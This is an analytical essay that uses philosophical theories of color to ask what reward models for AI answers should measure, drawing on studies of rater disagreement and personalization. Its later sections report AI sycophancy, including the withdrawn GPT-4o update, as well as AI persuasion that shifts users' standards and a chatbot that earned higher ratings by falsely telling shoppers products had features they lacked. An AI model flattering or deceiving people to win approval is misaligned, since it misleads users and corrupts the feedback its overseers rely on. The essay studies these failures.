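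Relationalists would say that A is best for the first kind of rater and C is best for the second, so the model needs a separate target for each. They might build the same personal model as the eliminativist but interpret a rater's change of mind differently. Suppose Omar picks the short answer because he is in a hurry, and later wishes he had read the long one. An eliminativist can only record that his approval changed, while a relationalist can say that his first vote was a mistake about which answer is better for him in ordinary circumstances, just as Sally was mistaken about the lemon. To use this distinction, developers have to say which circumstances count as ordinary for Omar.

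A company can take different views of different qualities. It could use the same standard of accuracy for all users, since the deadline for going to court doesn't depend on who is asking, and let the scores for length and layout vary from user to user.

### Occasion, user, group or population

Relationalists still have to decide how specific a target should be. A fine-grained color corresponds to a target for a single occasion, such as which answer is better for Ruth this afternoon, given what she knows and how much time she has. Targets for a user, a group or a population are more like coarse-grained colors. For Cohen, the conversational context determines which perceivers are relevant. There is no such context when a reward model is trained, so its developers have to decide which people are relevant.

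| Target | Counterpart in color | Data it needs |
|---|---|---|
| One occasion | Fine-grained color | Information about what the user wants this time |
| One user | Color for one person in ordinary circumstances | Repeated choices by that user |
| A group | Color for one type of perceiver | Choices by many members, and a way to assign new users |
| A population | Color for typical perceivers | Choices by a representative sample, with or without names |

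A reward model for the whole population needs the least data per user. *PEBS* trained its PRISM model on about 21,500 comparisons from 1,113 people, or roughly 19 each. The model could then be applied to any number of new users without asking them anything.

We can learn little about any one person from 19 comparisons. If someone chooses the longer answer about half the time, an estimate of that rate from 25 choices has a standard error of 10 percentage points. Ranking many models takes far more choices. In *Personalized Benchmarking*, Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) ranked 20 AI models separately for each of 115 Arena users who had voted at least 25 times. The average correlation between a user's own ranking and the overall ranking was 0.04 with the Bradley-Terry model and 0.43 with Elo ratings, a system from chess, computed from the same votes. Twenty models form 190 possible pairs, and these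 users had asked an average of 59 different questions. The low correlations may therefore reflect a shortage of votes as well as unusual tastes.

Datasets also differ in how much data they have on each person. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) uses the Community Alignment dataset, with a median of 225 comparisons per person after excluding people with fewer than 50. PRISM has about a tenth as many per person, so if a personal model shows no benefit there, the reason may be too little data rather than a lack of differences between people. *PerSPL* (2026) trains on 100 or 150 choices per person for Reddit summaries, but on Arena only 25 for people in the training data and 12 for new users.

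A target for one occasion can't depend on repeated votes, because the occasion happens only once. The system has to rely on the prompt, a question to the user or what it has learned from similar occasions. Fradkin and colleagues give the example of a user who usually likes detailed explanations but asks for a short one today. A model given only the user's general taste would get this wrong, and one given only the prompt would have no information about what this user considers short. In their simulations, using both kinds of information increased the average value of an answer by 0.81 points on the Bradley-Terry scale, compared with 0.25 for the prompt alone and 0.24 for the user's tastes alone. These gains aren't perfectly comparable, because the system with only the user's tastes had to pick a model before seeing any answers.

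In the same study, Fradkin and colleagues couldn't tell whether the variation in their data came from differences between users or from users changing their minds, because Arena rarely links votes from the same person on different days. They assumed that tastes are stable. If much of the variation comes from users changing their minds between occasions, 40 earlier choices will predict a user's next choice less well than the simulations suggest.

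Developers could adapt Cohen's rule for fine-grained colors and make a target more specific only where this would change which answer is best and they have enough data to tell the cases apart. In the A, B, C example, the best answer depends on the kind of user, but tailoring the answer is worthwhile only when the company is at least two thirds sure which kind it is serving. Below that threshold, the population's answer is better even for a company that cares only about each user's own preferences.

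### Data perspectivism

The closest existing view to relationalism about ratings is data perspectivism, a movement among researchers who create labeled datasets. When annotators disagree about whether a comment is offensive, for example, researchers have traditionally recorded the majority's answer as the one correct label. This label becomes part of the ground truth, the standard for training and testing a model. Perspectivists keep the annotators' disagreement in the ground truth.

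Federico Cabitza, Andrea Campagner and Valerio Basile distinguish two versions of the view. Weak perspectivists collect several labels for each item but then combine them into one. Strong perspectivists keep all the labels throughout training and testing. A weak perspectivist could still train a pooled model that puts B first, whereas a strong perspectivist would test whether the model can predict the ratings of both kinds of rater.

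Keeping the individual labels is useful whatever one thinks about quality, because a company that records who made each choice can later combine the choices by group or across the whole population. If it records only that A beat B in 49 percent of comparisons, it can't recover the two kinds of rater from that number. Kalra and colleagues' method recovers some of the differences between raters from anonymous choices, but it needs the individual comparisons and still requires each new user to answer some questions.

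Perspectivism is mainly a view about how to build datasets, so it doesn't imply relationalism. Byrne and Hilbert could keep every label to study who makes which mistakes, and an eliminativist could keep them as a record of approvals. Besides the labels, relationalists need to know whom each label is relative to, and perhaps whether that person was choosing for a quick task or a careful one. A dataset that records only that 60 percent preferred A preserves the disagreement but can't be used to set a target for any particular user.

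Perspectivists also have to decide which labels express a perspective. If Omar clicks the wrong answer by accident, keeping his vote in the ground truth doesn't preserve his point of view. Asking him the same question again might expose the accident, which can't be detected from a single vote.

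## Separating real differences between raters from noise

A personal target makes sense only if a person's judgments are stable and differ from other people's. A second vote might expose Omar's accidental click, but it can't always show where a difference between two ratings came from. There are at least six possible sources:

| Source of the difference | If the same rater judges again | Suitable response |
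|---|---|---|
| Different standards | Same rating | Keep the difference |
| Different use of the scale | Same rating | Adjust the scores |
| Inattention | Often a different rating | Collect more ratings |
| No settled opinion | Often a different rating | Treat the answers as about equal for that rater |
| Ambiguous prompt | Depends on whether the rater reads it the same way | Clarify the prompt |
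| Factual mistake | Same rating until someone corrects it | Check the facts |

A rater who believes that Jacob Zuma is still president of South Africa will keep preferring the wrong answer about who holds the office. Raters can therefore be consistent and still be wrong, and Byrne and Hilbert describe at least one of Brit and Mitt this way.

*Diverging Preferences* estimates how common some of these sources are. Raters disagreed about 39 percent of the pairs of answers in the MultiPref dataset and 24 percent in HelpSteer2. The researchers read samples of the disputed pairs and noted the likely causes, sometimes several for one pair. They listed length for 38 percent of the MultiPref sample and 44 percent of the HelpSteer2 sample, an unclear prompt for 20 and 22 percent, and errors for 14 and 24 percent.

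They conclude that most disagreements come from personal preferences, not mistakes. But they inferred the causes from the texts, and a difference in length doesn't prove that length decided anyone's vote. They also compared votes from different people, not repeated votes from the same person, so some of these preferences may have been temporary.

### Asking the same question twice

Researchers who collect labels for language data rarely check whether people repeat their own judgments. Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023), in *Consistency is Key*, searched an archive of more than 80,000 papers and found only 56 that reported such a check. In their own check, sixteen people labeled 50 items for each of four tasks and labeled them again two weeks later. Earlier annotators had disagreed about these items, so people would probably agree with their own earlier labels more often on ordinary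 ones.

| Question | Same person agrees | Two people agree | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the text offensive? | 74.4% | 68.3% | 6.1 |
| Is it positive, negative or objective? | 69.2% | 63.6% | 5.6 |
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 72.6% | 58.6% | 14.0 |
| Does an expression refer to something? | 80.5% | 76.2% | 4.3 |

People contradicted themselves about a quarter of the time, but they still agreed with themselves more than with each other. The gap between these two rates of agreement gives a measure of lasting differences between people. Suppose a person calls a certain text offensive with probability *p*, independently on each occasion. The person's two answers then agree with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)². If another person's probability is *q*, the two people agree with probability *pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*). Averaged over people, agreement with oneself exceeds agreement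 with others by twice the variance of *p* between people.

For offensive texts, the gap of 6.1 points implies a variance of about 0.03 in people's probabilities for the same text, or a standard deviation of about 17 percentage points. The variance within one person's answers, the average of *p*(1 − *p*), is about 0.13, four times as large, so a single answer is weak evidence of someone's lasting view.

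The gap is largest for judgments of whether one sentence follows from another, which most people would consider a matter of logic. People can evidently have lasting disagreements about questions that don't seem to depend on taste.

Abercrombie and colleagues hoped to use the two kinds of agreement to classify questions. A question would be subjective if people agreed with themselves but not with each other, and ambiguous or too difficult if they did neither. But when two researchers classified the items as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward, their classifications had no significant relation to either kind of agreement. The two researchers also agreed poorly with each other, so the problem may lie in their classifications and not in the method.

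For AI answers, the form of the question can matter as much as who answers it. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, had 33 annotators from a graduate course judge the same answers in two ways. They scored each answer from 1 to 5 and, separately, chose between two answers or declared a tie. An annotator's scores implied the same result as that annotator's own choice 60 percent of the time, while two different annotators who both chose directly agreed 59 percent of the time. If a tie counts as compatible with any choice, the figures are 88 and 81 percent, so annotators contradicted themselves less often than they contradicted each other. But most pairs of answers that caused strong disagreement in one format did not cause it in the other. A personal reward model trained on someone's scores might therefore learn different tastes from one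 trained on their choices.

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories, which is close to what a personal reward model has to predict. Ten of them judged the same pairs again three days later, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68 percent. The rate was 74 percent when they had first called an answer much better and 59 percent when they had called it slightly better, but the sample is so small that this difference could be due to chance. Everyone judged answers to their own questions, so the experiment can't show how often two people would agree about the same pair.

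This inconsistency limits how well any model can predict a person's choices. Ignoring ties, if people repeat a choice 74 percent of the time, even a perfect model of their tastes would correctly predict only 74 to 85 percent of single choices. The upper figure assumes that people pick their usual answer 85 percent of the time in every comparison, and the lower one that some choices are certain and the rest are coin tosses. The reward model in the same study predicted 72.8 percent of the clear preferences, so it may have been close to the limit.

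People may be more consistent when they describe answers than when they choose between them. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated the similarity of two AI answers on a five-point scale and later saw some pairs again in reverse order. They gave the same rating for overall similarity in 16 of 24 cases and for similarity of meaning in 19. A five-point rating is harder to repeat than a choice between two answers, but 24 cases are too few for a firm comparison.

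An average can also be stable when individuals aren't. *LLMAdBench* (2026) collected preferences about how advertisements appear in AI answers. It repeatedly split the data into random halves, which gave almost the same overall preferences, with a reliability of about 0.97 out of 1. This shows that a pooled target can be measured very precisely, but not that people agree, since a population split 60 to 40 will also be split about 60 to 40 in each half.

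### When identical answers get different scores

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that many ratings don't express a preference. In PRISM, they found 683 pairs of ratings in which one person had scored answers to two nearly identical prompts. In 136 of these pairs, the scores were at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. In 70 of those 136, the AI had given different answers to the same prompt, and a person can reasonably score different answers differently. In 44, the prompt, answer and AI model were all the same.

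For each case, the researchers coded the type of content, the quality of the answer, the pattern of scores, whether criteria could conflict, and whether anyone could plausibly have a stable preference about it. They used these codes to sort the cases into four categories.

| Category | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No real opinion | 25 (57%) | A standard reply to "Hello": 10, 50 and 100 |
| Opinion formed on the spot | 14 (32%) | A neutral reply about whether Kanye is a good role model: 87 and 54 |
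| Confusion or inattention | 4 (9%) | A reply that only repeated the prompt: 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 (2%) | A reply agreeing with a political statement: 63 and 85 |

The 44 cases include only repeats where somebody's score changed by at least 15 points, so a stable preference could hardly appear among them. The 2 percent figure therefore doesn't show what share of all ratings express genuine preferences. The cases also can't show how often raters contradict themselves without a count of the identical repeats that got similar scores.

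The coding also partly determines the result, because the researchers, not the raters, decided whether a preference was plausible. They decided that nobody could have a preference about a greeting, but someone might give "Hi there!" 100 points for being polite and later 10 points for being useless. Both standards are intelligible, even if the rater should have chosen one and kept to it.

The second dataset, PluriHarms, contains ratings of how harmful prompts are. Three pairs of prompts asked for the same thing in different words. In 71 percent of cases, a person's two ratings of a pair were within 15 points of each other, but in 17 percent they were more than 30 points apart.

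Removing the least consistent raters changed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6 percent of the prompts. The more consistent half of the raters gave harm ratings 13 points higher on average. Inconsistent raters may really be more lenient, but people who rate nearly everything close to 100 also have little room to be inconsistent. A company that filters raters for consistency could therefore end up selecting the strictest ones.

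### How much weight to give a few ratings

A company can combine a person's own average rating with the overall average, rather than trusting the person's ratings completely or ignoring them. Statisticians call this shrinkage because it pulls unusual averages toward the overall one.

Let *t* be the variance between people's true averages, *s* the variance of one person's ratings around their own true average, and *n* the number of ratings from that person. The average of the *n* ratings misses the person's true average with variance *s*/*n*, while the population's average misses it with variance *t*. The best combination weights each figure in inverse proportion to its variance, so the person's own average gets the weight

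*w* = (*n*/*s*) / (*n*/*s* + 1/*t*) = *t* / (*t* + *s*/*n*)

If *t* = 1 and *s* = 4, four ratings give a weight of 0.5 and 36 give 0.9. Suppose the population's average score is 60 and Ruth's is 80. The estimate for Ruth would be 70 after four ratings and 78 after 36. These values are realistic, because the repeated judgments of offensive texts imply a ratio of *s* to *t* of about 4. For unique green, a single session would get a weight of about 0.65.

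*PEBS* applies shrinkage to PRISM. A pooled reward model scores each answer, and a straight line for each rater converts that score into a prediction of the rater's own score. The line's height represents how generous the rater is, and its slope represents how much the rater's scores rise when the model's score rises. *PEBS* shrinks both toward the population's values. The table gives the typical error for 1,394 raters, in points on a 100-point scale.

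| Method | Error |
|---|---|
| One line for everyone | 25.5 |
| A line for each rater, without shrinkage | 23.7 |
| A line for each rater, with shrinkage | 23.3 |

Shrinkage reduced the error by 8.6 percent compared with one line for everyone, and by 9.7 percent on PluriHarms. When it predicted later PRISM ratings from earlier ones, the reduction was still 7.6 percent, so these personal differences lasted at least through the data collection. Shrinkage began to help once a rater had given five ratings, while separate lines without shrinkage needed about 20. With around three ratings, shrinkage did worse than one line for everyone, and it made predictions worse for 28 percent of raters. It pulls estimates for people with few ratings hardest toward the average, which is a particular risk for minorities that the data barely represent.

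Most of the gain comes from adjusting the height of the line. Adjusting only the height reduces the error by 7.5 percent, while adjusting only the slope reduces it by 0.7 percent. The adjustment therefore mostly reflects that some people give higher scores than others, not that they like different answers. A line with a positive slope also can't change the order of two answers, so the share of choices predicted correctly stayed at 68.3 percent. If the pooled model ranked the short answer first, the adjusted model would still rank it first for Omar.

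The adjustment helps remove apparent disagreements, since two people may think equally well of an answer even if one gives it 60 points and the other gives it 80. To capture different tastes, developers would have to apply shrinkage to something that can change the order of answers, such as the weight each user gives to brevity and explanation.

### Whether a rater's group predicts ratings

If people with similar backgrounds gave similar ratings, a company could learn something about new users before they rated anything. *PEBS* tested age, gender, region, education, political orientation and English fluency. Only gender had a statistically reliable effect, and it explained 1.8 percent of the variance in the height of raters' lines.

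In the example with *t* = 1 and *s* = 4, shrinking four ratings toward the population's average leaves an error variance of 0.5. Shrinking them toward the average of a group that explains 1.8 percent of the differences between people would lower the error variance only to 0.495. If groups explained half of the differences, it would fall to 0.33.

The PRISM result is about how generously people score, so demographic traits might still predict which answers they prefer. According to the survey paper *Beyond Consensus*, the effect of group identity depends on the task. Political and racial attitudes correlate with judgments of toxicity, and members of a community label gang-related language differently than academics do. Demographic traits explain much less about judgments of word similarity. Moral values influence judgments of offensiveness more than geography or culture does. The paper also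 warns against the ecological fallacy, which is assuming that each member of a group has the group's average view.

Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic, ideological and psychological variables explained little or none of the variation in raters' inconsistency, so a company can't screen out unreliable raters with a questionnaire about these traits.

Where groups do differ, *NUTMEG* (2025) presents a statistical model that estimates both the correct label for each group and the competence of each annotator. If a group consistently gives a different label, the model can treat this as a real difference instead of an error. This helps filter out spam while keeping the labels of minority groups. But a careful annotator could still receive a low competence estimate if their standards differ from their group's.

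A simpler model that Liu and colleagues describe has the same weakness in a stronger form. It gives each rater a reliability β but assumes that everyone shares the same scores *r*₁ and *r*₂ for the two answers:

*P*(rater prefers the first answer) = σ(β(*r*₁ − *r*₂))

A rater with a β of zero is guessing. Suppose the shared scores favor the short answer and Omar always picks the long one. The model can fit his choices only with a negative β, as if he recognized the better answer and chose the other one. If the developers allow only positive values, his β will be close to zero, and he will look like someone who isn't paying attention.

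### Divided or undecided

If each rater votes only once, an even split could come from two firm camps or from raters who are all undecided. A second vote from each person would distinguish these cases, because people with firm preferences would repeat their votes, while undecided people would do so only half the time.

Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, address a related problem. They use a reward model that gives each answer an average value *r* and a standard deviation *s*, which represents how much judgments of the answer vary. The probability that the first answer wins is

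*P* = Φ((*r*₁ − *r*₂) / √(*s*₁² + *s*₂²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the averages are 1 and 0 and both standard deviations are 1, the first answer wins 76 percent of the time. If the averages are 2 and 0 and both standard deviations are 2, it also wins 76 percent of the time. Multiplying every average and standard deviation by the same number never changes a probability. So choices alone can't show whether the answers are close in value and judgments vary little, or the answers are far apart and judgments vary a lot.

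Their solution is to add two anchor labels for each answer, such as whether it is at least acceptable and whether it is good. These correspond to two fixed points on the scale, τ₁ and τ₂. Let *z*₁ and *z*₂ be the results of applying the inverse of Φ to the probabilities that a judgment reaches each point. Then

*s* = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (*z*₁ − *z*₂) and *r* = τ₁ + *s* *z*₁

Suppose "acceptable" is at 0 and "good" is at 1. If an answer is judged acceptable 84 percent of the time and good 50 percent of the time, *z*₁ is about 1 and *z*₂ is 0, so *r* and *s* are both about 1. If another answer is judged acceptable 69 percent of the time and good 50 percent of the time, *r* is still 1 but *s* is about 2. The two answers have the same average value, but judgments of the second vary twice as much.

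Fang and colleagues report better results than earlier methods on four datasets with diverging preferences. But their model doesn't include rater identity, so a large *s* could mean that people differ from one another or that each person's judgments vary. They also took their anchor labels from other reward models and from language models acting as judges, which provide no direct evidence of how much human opinions vary. Even with human anchor labels, a company would need repeated judgments from identifiable people to distinguish disagreement between people from inconsistency in each person's judgments.

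### Which target the evidence favors

Liu and colleagues leave open whether developers should estimate an average, a group's preferences or an individual's, and when the data are sufficient for each. The repeat studies support personal targets for qualities such as length and format, if developers collect enough choices from each user. People have lasting differences, but a single judgment usually contains more noise than information about them. For factual accuracy, a pooled target is better even if a rater consistently makes the same mistake, although an expert may need to correct the votes.

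Group targets are best supported for questions such as offensiveness, where a community's attitudes can be part of what makes the answer correct. PRISM's results give little reason to infer a user's general standards from their demographic group.

A shortage of data about a rater affects the company's estimate of what he wants, but it doesn't necessarily change what the company is trying to estimate. If Omar has rated nothing, his own ratings get zero weight, and the population's average is the best available guess about what he wants. The company can use that guess and still count his later choices as evidence that it was wrong about him.

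## Where ratings of quality differ from color

David Hume used color as a model for value in the eighteenth century, and many philosophers have followed him. Cohen hopes that his theory of color will also help with moral and aesthetic properties. But he warns that its lessons may not carry over if the facts about those properties are different, and he recommends settling the theory of color before deciding how far to extend it. The quality of an AI answer differs from color in several ways that affect what a reward model should measure.

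### Changing your mind for a reason

Suppose Omar points out to Ruth that the short answer doesn't tell her what to do if the landlord refuses to pay. She may decide that she was wrong to prefer it. By contrast, the chip will still look yellowish to Mitt whatever Brit says about it.

In *Response to Dan López de Sa*, John McDowell (2006) says that a valuable thing merits a certain response from us, while a red thing only has to cause one. He had insisted on this difference when he first compared values with colors. So if we explain value by people's responses, we can count only those that come from recognizing a reason. McDowell adds that our understanding of what is valuable is unfinished, and that no theory should imply that we already have everything right. By this standard, a high approval rate shows that an answer causes approval, but not whether it merits approval.

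Raters sometimes change their judgments when they think about their reasons. In *Label from Somewhere*, Arzberger, Offerman and colleagues (2026) asked 30 crowd workers to judge the fairness of short texts, mark the words that influenced them and explain how their own background affected their reading. The questions made people deliberate more slowly, and some changed their view. The study was qualitative, so it can't show how often this would happen in ordinary rating work.

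Raters may also overlook something that an answer takes for granted. *Navigating the Conceptual Multiverse* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks whether we should fear death. The AI replies that fearing death isn't useful, which answers an easier question. Ye and colleagues built a system that displays such hidden decisions and lets people change them. Some of their 15 participants wrote instructions for how an AI should handle a controversial request, once after comparing four sample answers and again after working through the decisions behind the possible answers. Participants said the system helped them see what an answer assumed. A rater who notices that an answer addresses a different question has a reason to withdraw their approval, whereas someone looking at a green chip has nothing similar to notice.

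A dataset of votes doesn't include these reasons. In *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment*, Fazelpour and Fleisher (2025) argue that people learn more from disagreement when they exchange justifications as well as verdicts, even on questions with objective answers. A company could let Ruth and Omar explain their votes to each other and then vote again. If they still disagreed, their difference would be more like the one between Brit and Mitt. If they agreed, the company would have to check that one of them hadn't just given in.

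Relationalists can accept all of this, because reasons can also be relative to a person. Ruth has to act this afternoon, which gives her, but not Omar, a reason to prefer the short answer. McDowell rejects the idea of truth "for so-and-so", but it can be true without qualification that the short answer serves Ruth better. He would reject the idea that an answer serves Ruth better just because she approves of it.

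He also urges caution about disagreements that survive discussion. Two people can disagree without either being to blame even when only one is right, because someone may be unable to recognize a good argument through no fault of their own. So if Ruth and Omar still disagree after an hour's discussion, it doesn't follow that both are right. But when someone dislikes emoji, there may be no argument they are failing to recognize, and color is a better model for that case.

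### Facts that don't depend on the user

Whether a program runs, or whether a court case cited in an answer exists, doesn't depend on what the user thinks of the answer. Users' votes are a poor guide to such facts. *Search Arena* (2025) collected people's votes between answers from AI models that can search the web. In a statistical model of those votes, citations that supported a claim made an answer more popular (coefficient 0.29), and irrelevant citations had almost the same effect (0.27). Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect.

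Replacing people with AI judges doesn't solve this problem if the judges can't look anything up. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) examined such judges, including Skywork, a trained reward model that was 12.8 points less likely to choose an answer with more citations. People tend to prefer more citations, but neither preference depends much on whether the cited source supports the claim.

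The obvious solution is to score the parts of quality separately. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2025) describes a system that combines an ordinary reward model with programs that check an answer's factual claims and whether it follows strict instructions, such as a word limit. The rule for combining the results matters. Suppose that *t*(*y*, *u*) is how much user *u* likes the style of answer *y*, *e*(*y*) is the number of serious errors in it, and the total score is

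*t*(*y*, *u*) − *c* *e*(*y*)

Suppose Ruth gives a style score of 3 to a neat answer with a false court deadline and 1 to a plain answer with the right one. The plain answer scores higher only if the penalty *c* for the error is more than 2. A strong enough taste for style can outweigh any fixed penalty. A company could instead reject every answer with a serious error before considering style, but then a single mistake by the checking program could eliminate a good answer.

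Splitting quality in this way is compatible with relationalism. How much a fact matters can depend on the user even when the fact itself doesn't. For example, a rough estimate of a wall's area is fine for someone buying paint but useless to an engineer.

Some facts about the user also don't depend on the user's opinion. If Ruth asks for fewer than 100 words, an answer of 150 words fails to meet her request even if she likes it. Similarly, *OP-Bench* (2026), a test for AI assistants that remember their users, checks whether an assistant will agree that it remembers something that isn't in its memory. An assistant that agrees is wrong, even if the user is pleased.

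### Pleasing the judge

On the dispositionalist's view, altering people's tongues could stop phenol from being bitter. If a company defines good answers as those that users approve of, its AI could likewise meet that definition by changing the users. It could also flatter users without changing them, which AI researchers call sycophancy.

OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model on April 25, 2025, and began withdrawing it three days later because it flattered users, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users who tried the model before its release seemed to like it, while some expert testers said it felt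 slightly off. OpenAI trusted the users, a decision it later described as "the wrong call". This mistake is hard to explain if an answer is good whenever users approve of it.

Information about a user can make sycophancy worse. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) wrote 3,298 messages from invented people, designed to tempt an AI to agree when it shouldn't. They sent the messages to 14 models, with and without a one-paragraph profile of the sender. The profile increased the rate of inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points on average. The rate rose for every model, and the increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference, so the cause wasn't just the extra text. These figures don't measure how often models flatter real users, because most real messages aren't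 designed to tempt a model to agree.

*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) also found that models usually agreed more when they had a profile of the user, although Llama 4 Scout did not. It points out that a model can personalize its answers without repeating the user's opinions. For example, if an assistant knows that Omar likes explanations, it can disagree with him and explain its reasons at length.

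These experiments tested models that write answers, not personal reward models. A personal reward model will favor flattery only if the user tends to vote for it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues calculated from votes in three datasets how much more often people preferred the more agreeable answer than the less agreeable one. The table gives the difference in percentage points.

| Type of claim by the user | HH-RLHF | Arena | Community Alignment |
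|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

People therefore don't have a strong general preference for agreement, and the preference they do have is partly reasonable, because an AI should agree with valid claims. The Arena figure for invalid moral claims is more worrying. The preference for agreement was also stronger when the user seemed unwilling to hear other views. A personal reward model trained on such votes would tend to reward agreement most for the people least open to correction.

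AI judges can have the same bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked a language model to write grading rules for values such as supportiveness, without mentioning sycophancy. The rules for supportiveness gave credit to answers that "validate their views". The researchers then chose 20 values likely to cause sycophancy and trained a small model on rules that emphasized or suppressed each one. The rate of inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9 percent when the rules emphasized the value and 36.9 percent when they suppressed it.

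### Changing the judge

AI models can also change what people think. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), people rated their agreement with a policy before and after a written conversation with an AI or a human persuader. The AI models moved ratings 4.6 points further on a 100-point scale than elite competitive debaters did. In another experiment, people could donate any part of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with a conversation about something else, talking to an AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, and talking to a professional fundraiser raised it by 7 pence.

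Most of the change in opinion faded. After five to ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, while the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. People also have to take part in a persuasive conversation before it can affect them. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 people a chatbot for everyday use. With some, it secretly argued against their opinion of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. After eight weeks, support for the policy had moved about 1 percentage point in the intended direction, which is indistinguishable from zero, though a more sensitive scale detected a small shift. A single openly persuasive conversation moved support by 21 points.

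This is the best evidence against the fear that chatbots will gradually change their users without anyone noticing. But 40 percent of the people who used the secretly persuasive chatbot never had a conversation that mentioned universal basic income, whereas everyone who uses a chatbot sees its style in every answer. People's standards for answers might therefore change more than their political opinions, though neither experiment measured this.

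Suppose Omar would initially give a long answer 2 points and a short one 1 point. The short answer also tells him that legal detail is for lawyers, and reading this changes his standards so that he would give it 3 points. Let *a*(*y*, *u*) be the approval that answer *y* gets from a user with standards *u*, and let *u*′ be the user's standards after reading *y*. A system that maximizes *a*(*y*, *u*′) will choose the short answer, while one that maximizes *a*(*y*, *u*) will choose the long one.

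Using the earlier standards, *u*, is like defining bitterness by how things taste to people as they are now. It removes the incentive to change Omar, even by teaching him. If he learned enough law to see that an answer he once liked was shallow, the system would keep giving him shallow answers. McDowell's distinction suggests the compromise of accepting a change in someone's standards if good reasons caused it.

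But people may not be able to tell which of their changes meet this condition. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, the number of factual claims in a conversation predicted its effect on people's opinions better than the number of accurate claims did. People's sense that their partner had lied or made things up was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with the share of claims that were false. So a company couldn't rely on Omar to report whether he had been taught or misled, and would have to check what the AI had told him.

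### When a user is wrong about what is good for her

A viewer can be right about a fine-grained color and wrong about the coarse-grained one, as Sally was about the lemon. A similar definition for answers would be:

*y* is good for *u* if and only if *u* would approve of *y* in the circumstances relevant to judging it.

By this definition, Omar's hasty vote for the short answer can be a mistake.

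Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, show how a reward model can learn this kind of mistake. They trained chatbots to advise shoppers who couldn't see the products' features and had to ask. A shopper who bought nothing scored 0, and one whose purchase lacked a required feature scored −1. If the product was suitable, the score was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid. Someone who paid $500 when the cheapest suitable television cost $400 would score 0.8.

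Training a chatbot on ratings that shoppers gave its advice right after the conversation raised its ratings, but the shoppers' actual scores fell below zero. In one example, the chatbot falsely told a shopper who wanted a television with 8K resolution that two of the models had it. Before buying, a shopper can only predict how the purchase will turn out, and the chatbot can influence that prediction. Liang and colleagues therefore simulate the purchase and its result before asking for a rating. Exaggerating then no longer improves the chatbot's ratings, and in the experiment both the ratings and the scores rose. A language model simulated the shoppers in the training, but real people in a later study also got better results and were more satisfied.

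Hardin demanded an independent test of whose color experience is correct, and nobody has found one for exact hues. Ruth can often test an answer by following it. In this respect, mistakes about quality are easier to make sense of than mistakes about color.

But somebody has to decide which circumstances are relevant. Cohen quotes David Lewis's suggestion that normal light is the range of light that most people mostly encounter. This works well enough for tomatoes, but it would be a bad rule for ratings. If most people rate an answer by tapping a button as soon as they have read it, those would be the normal circumstances, and they are the ones in which the shoppers were wrong. Defining the relevant circumstances as those in which Ruth judges correctly would be uninformative.

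Another of Cohen's examples is more useful. If a salmon steak looked indigo to us, we wouldn't want to eat it, even after learning that it looked pink to some other creature. We are the relevant perceivers because our nutrition is at stake. By the same reasoning, Ruth's interests should determine when and how she judges an answer about her deposit, which is a reason to let her choose. She might decide that her verdict next month counts for more than today's.

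At present, companies mostly make this choice. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement about the withdrawn update, OpenAI said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction and to let users control more of ChatGPT's behavior. A company that earns more when people use its product more has an incentive to prefer circumstances in which they are easily satisfied, so its choice needs some outside scrutiny.

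Waiting for the result also has problems. Ruth could follow excellent advice and still lose in court because of an unsympathetic judge. Averaging over many users would reduce the effect of luck, but a company can't do that when it is trying to learn about Ruth alone. She may also never discover some results. If the law entitled her to twice her deposit and the answer didn't mention it, she might get her deposit back and remain satisfied, never learning that she was owed more.

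### People who have no vote

Mitt is no worse off if the chip is unique green for Brit, but an answer that is good for Ruth can be bad for her landlord, who doesn't rate it. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports experiments on people in conflict with someone else. People who received sycophantic responses were less willing to repair the relationship than people who received other responses, by 28 percent when they read about a hypothetical conflict and by 10 percent when they had a live conversation with the AI. The sycophantic responses also mentioned the other person and their point of view less often, which may partly explain the result.

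Giving users more time or information won't always fix this. Someone who regrets losing a friend may come to see that the advice was bad, but someone who got help cheating a tenant may be just as pleased with it a year later.

A relationalist can say that the same answer is good for Ruth and bad for the landlord. This describes the conflict accurately but doesn't tell a company which answer to give. It might use a score like

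*v*(*y*, *u*) − *w* *h*(*y*)

where *v* is the answer's value to the user, *h* is the harm to other people and *w* is the weight given to that harm. The user can't be the one who sets *w*, because a person who wanted to hurt somebody could then set it to zero. If raters help to choose it, they should be acting as representatives of the public, in Coyne's sense, and not expressing their own tastes as customers.

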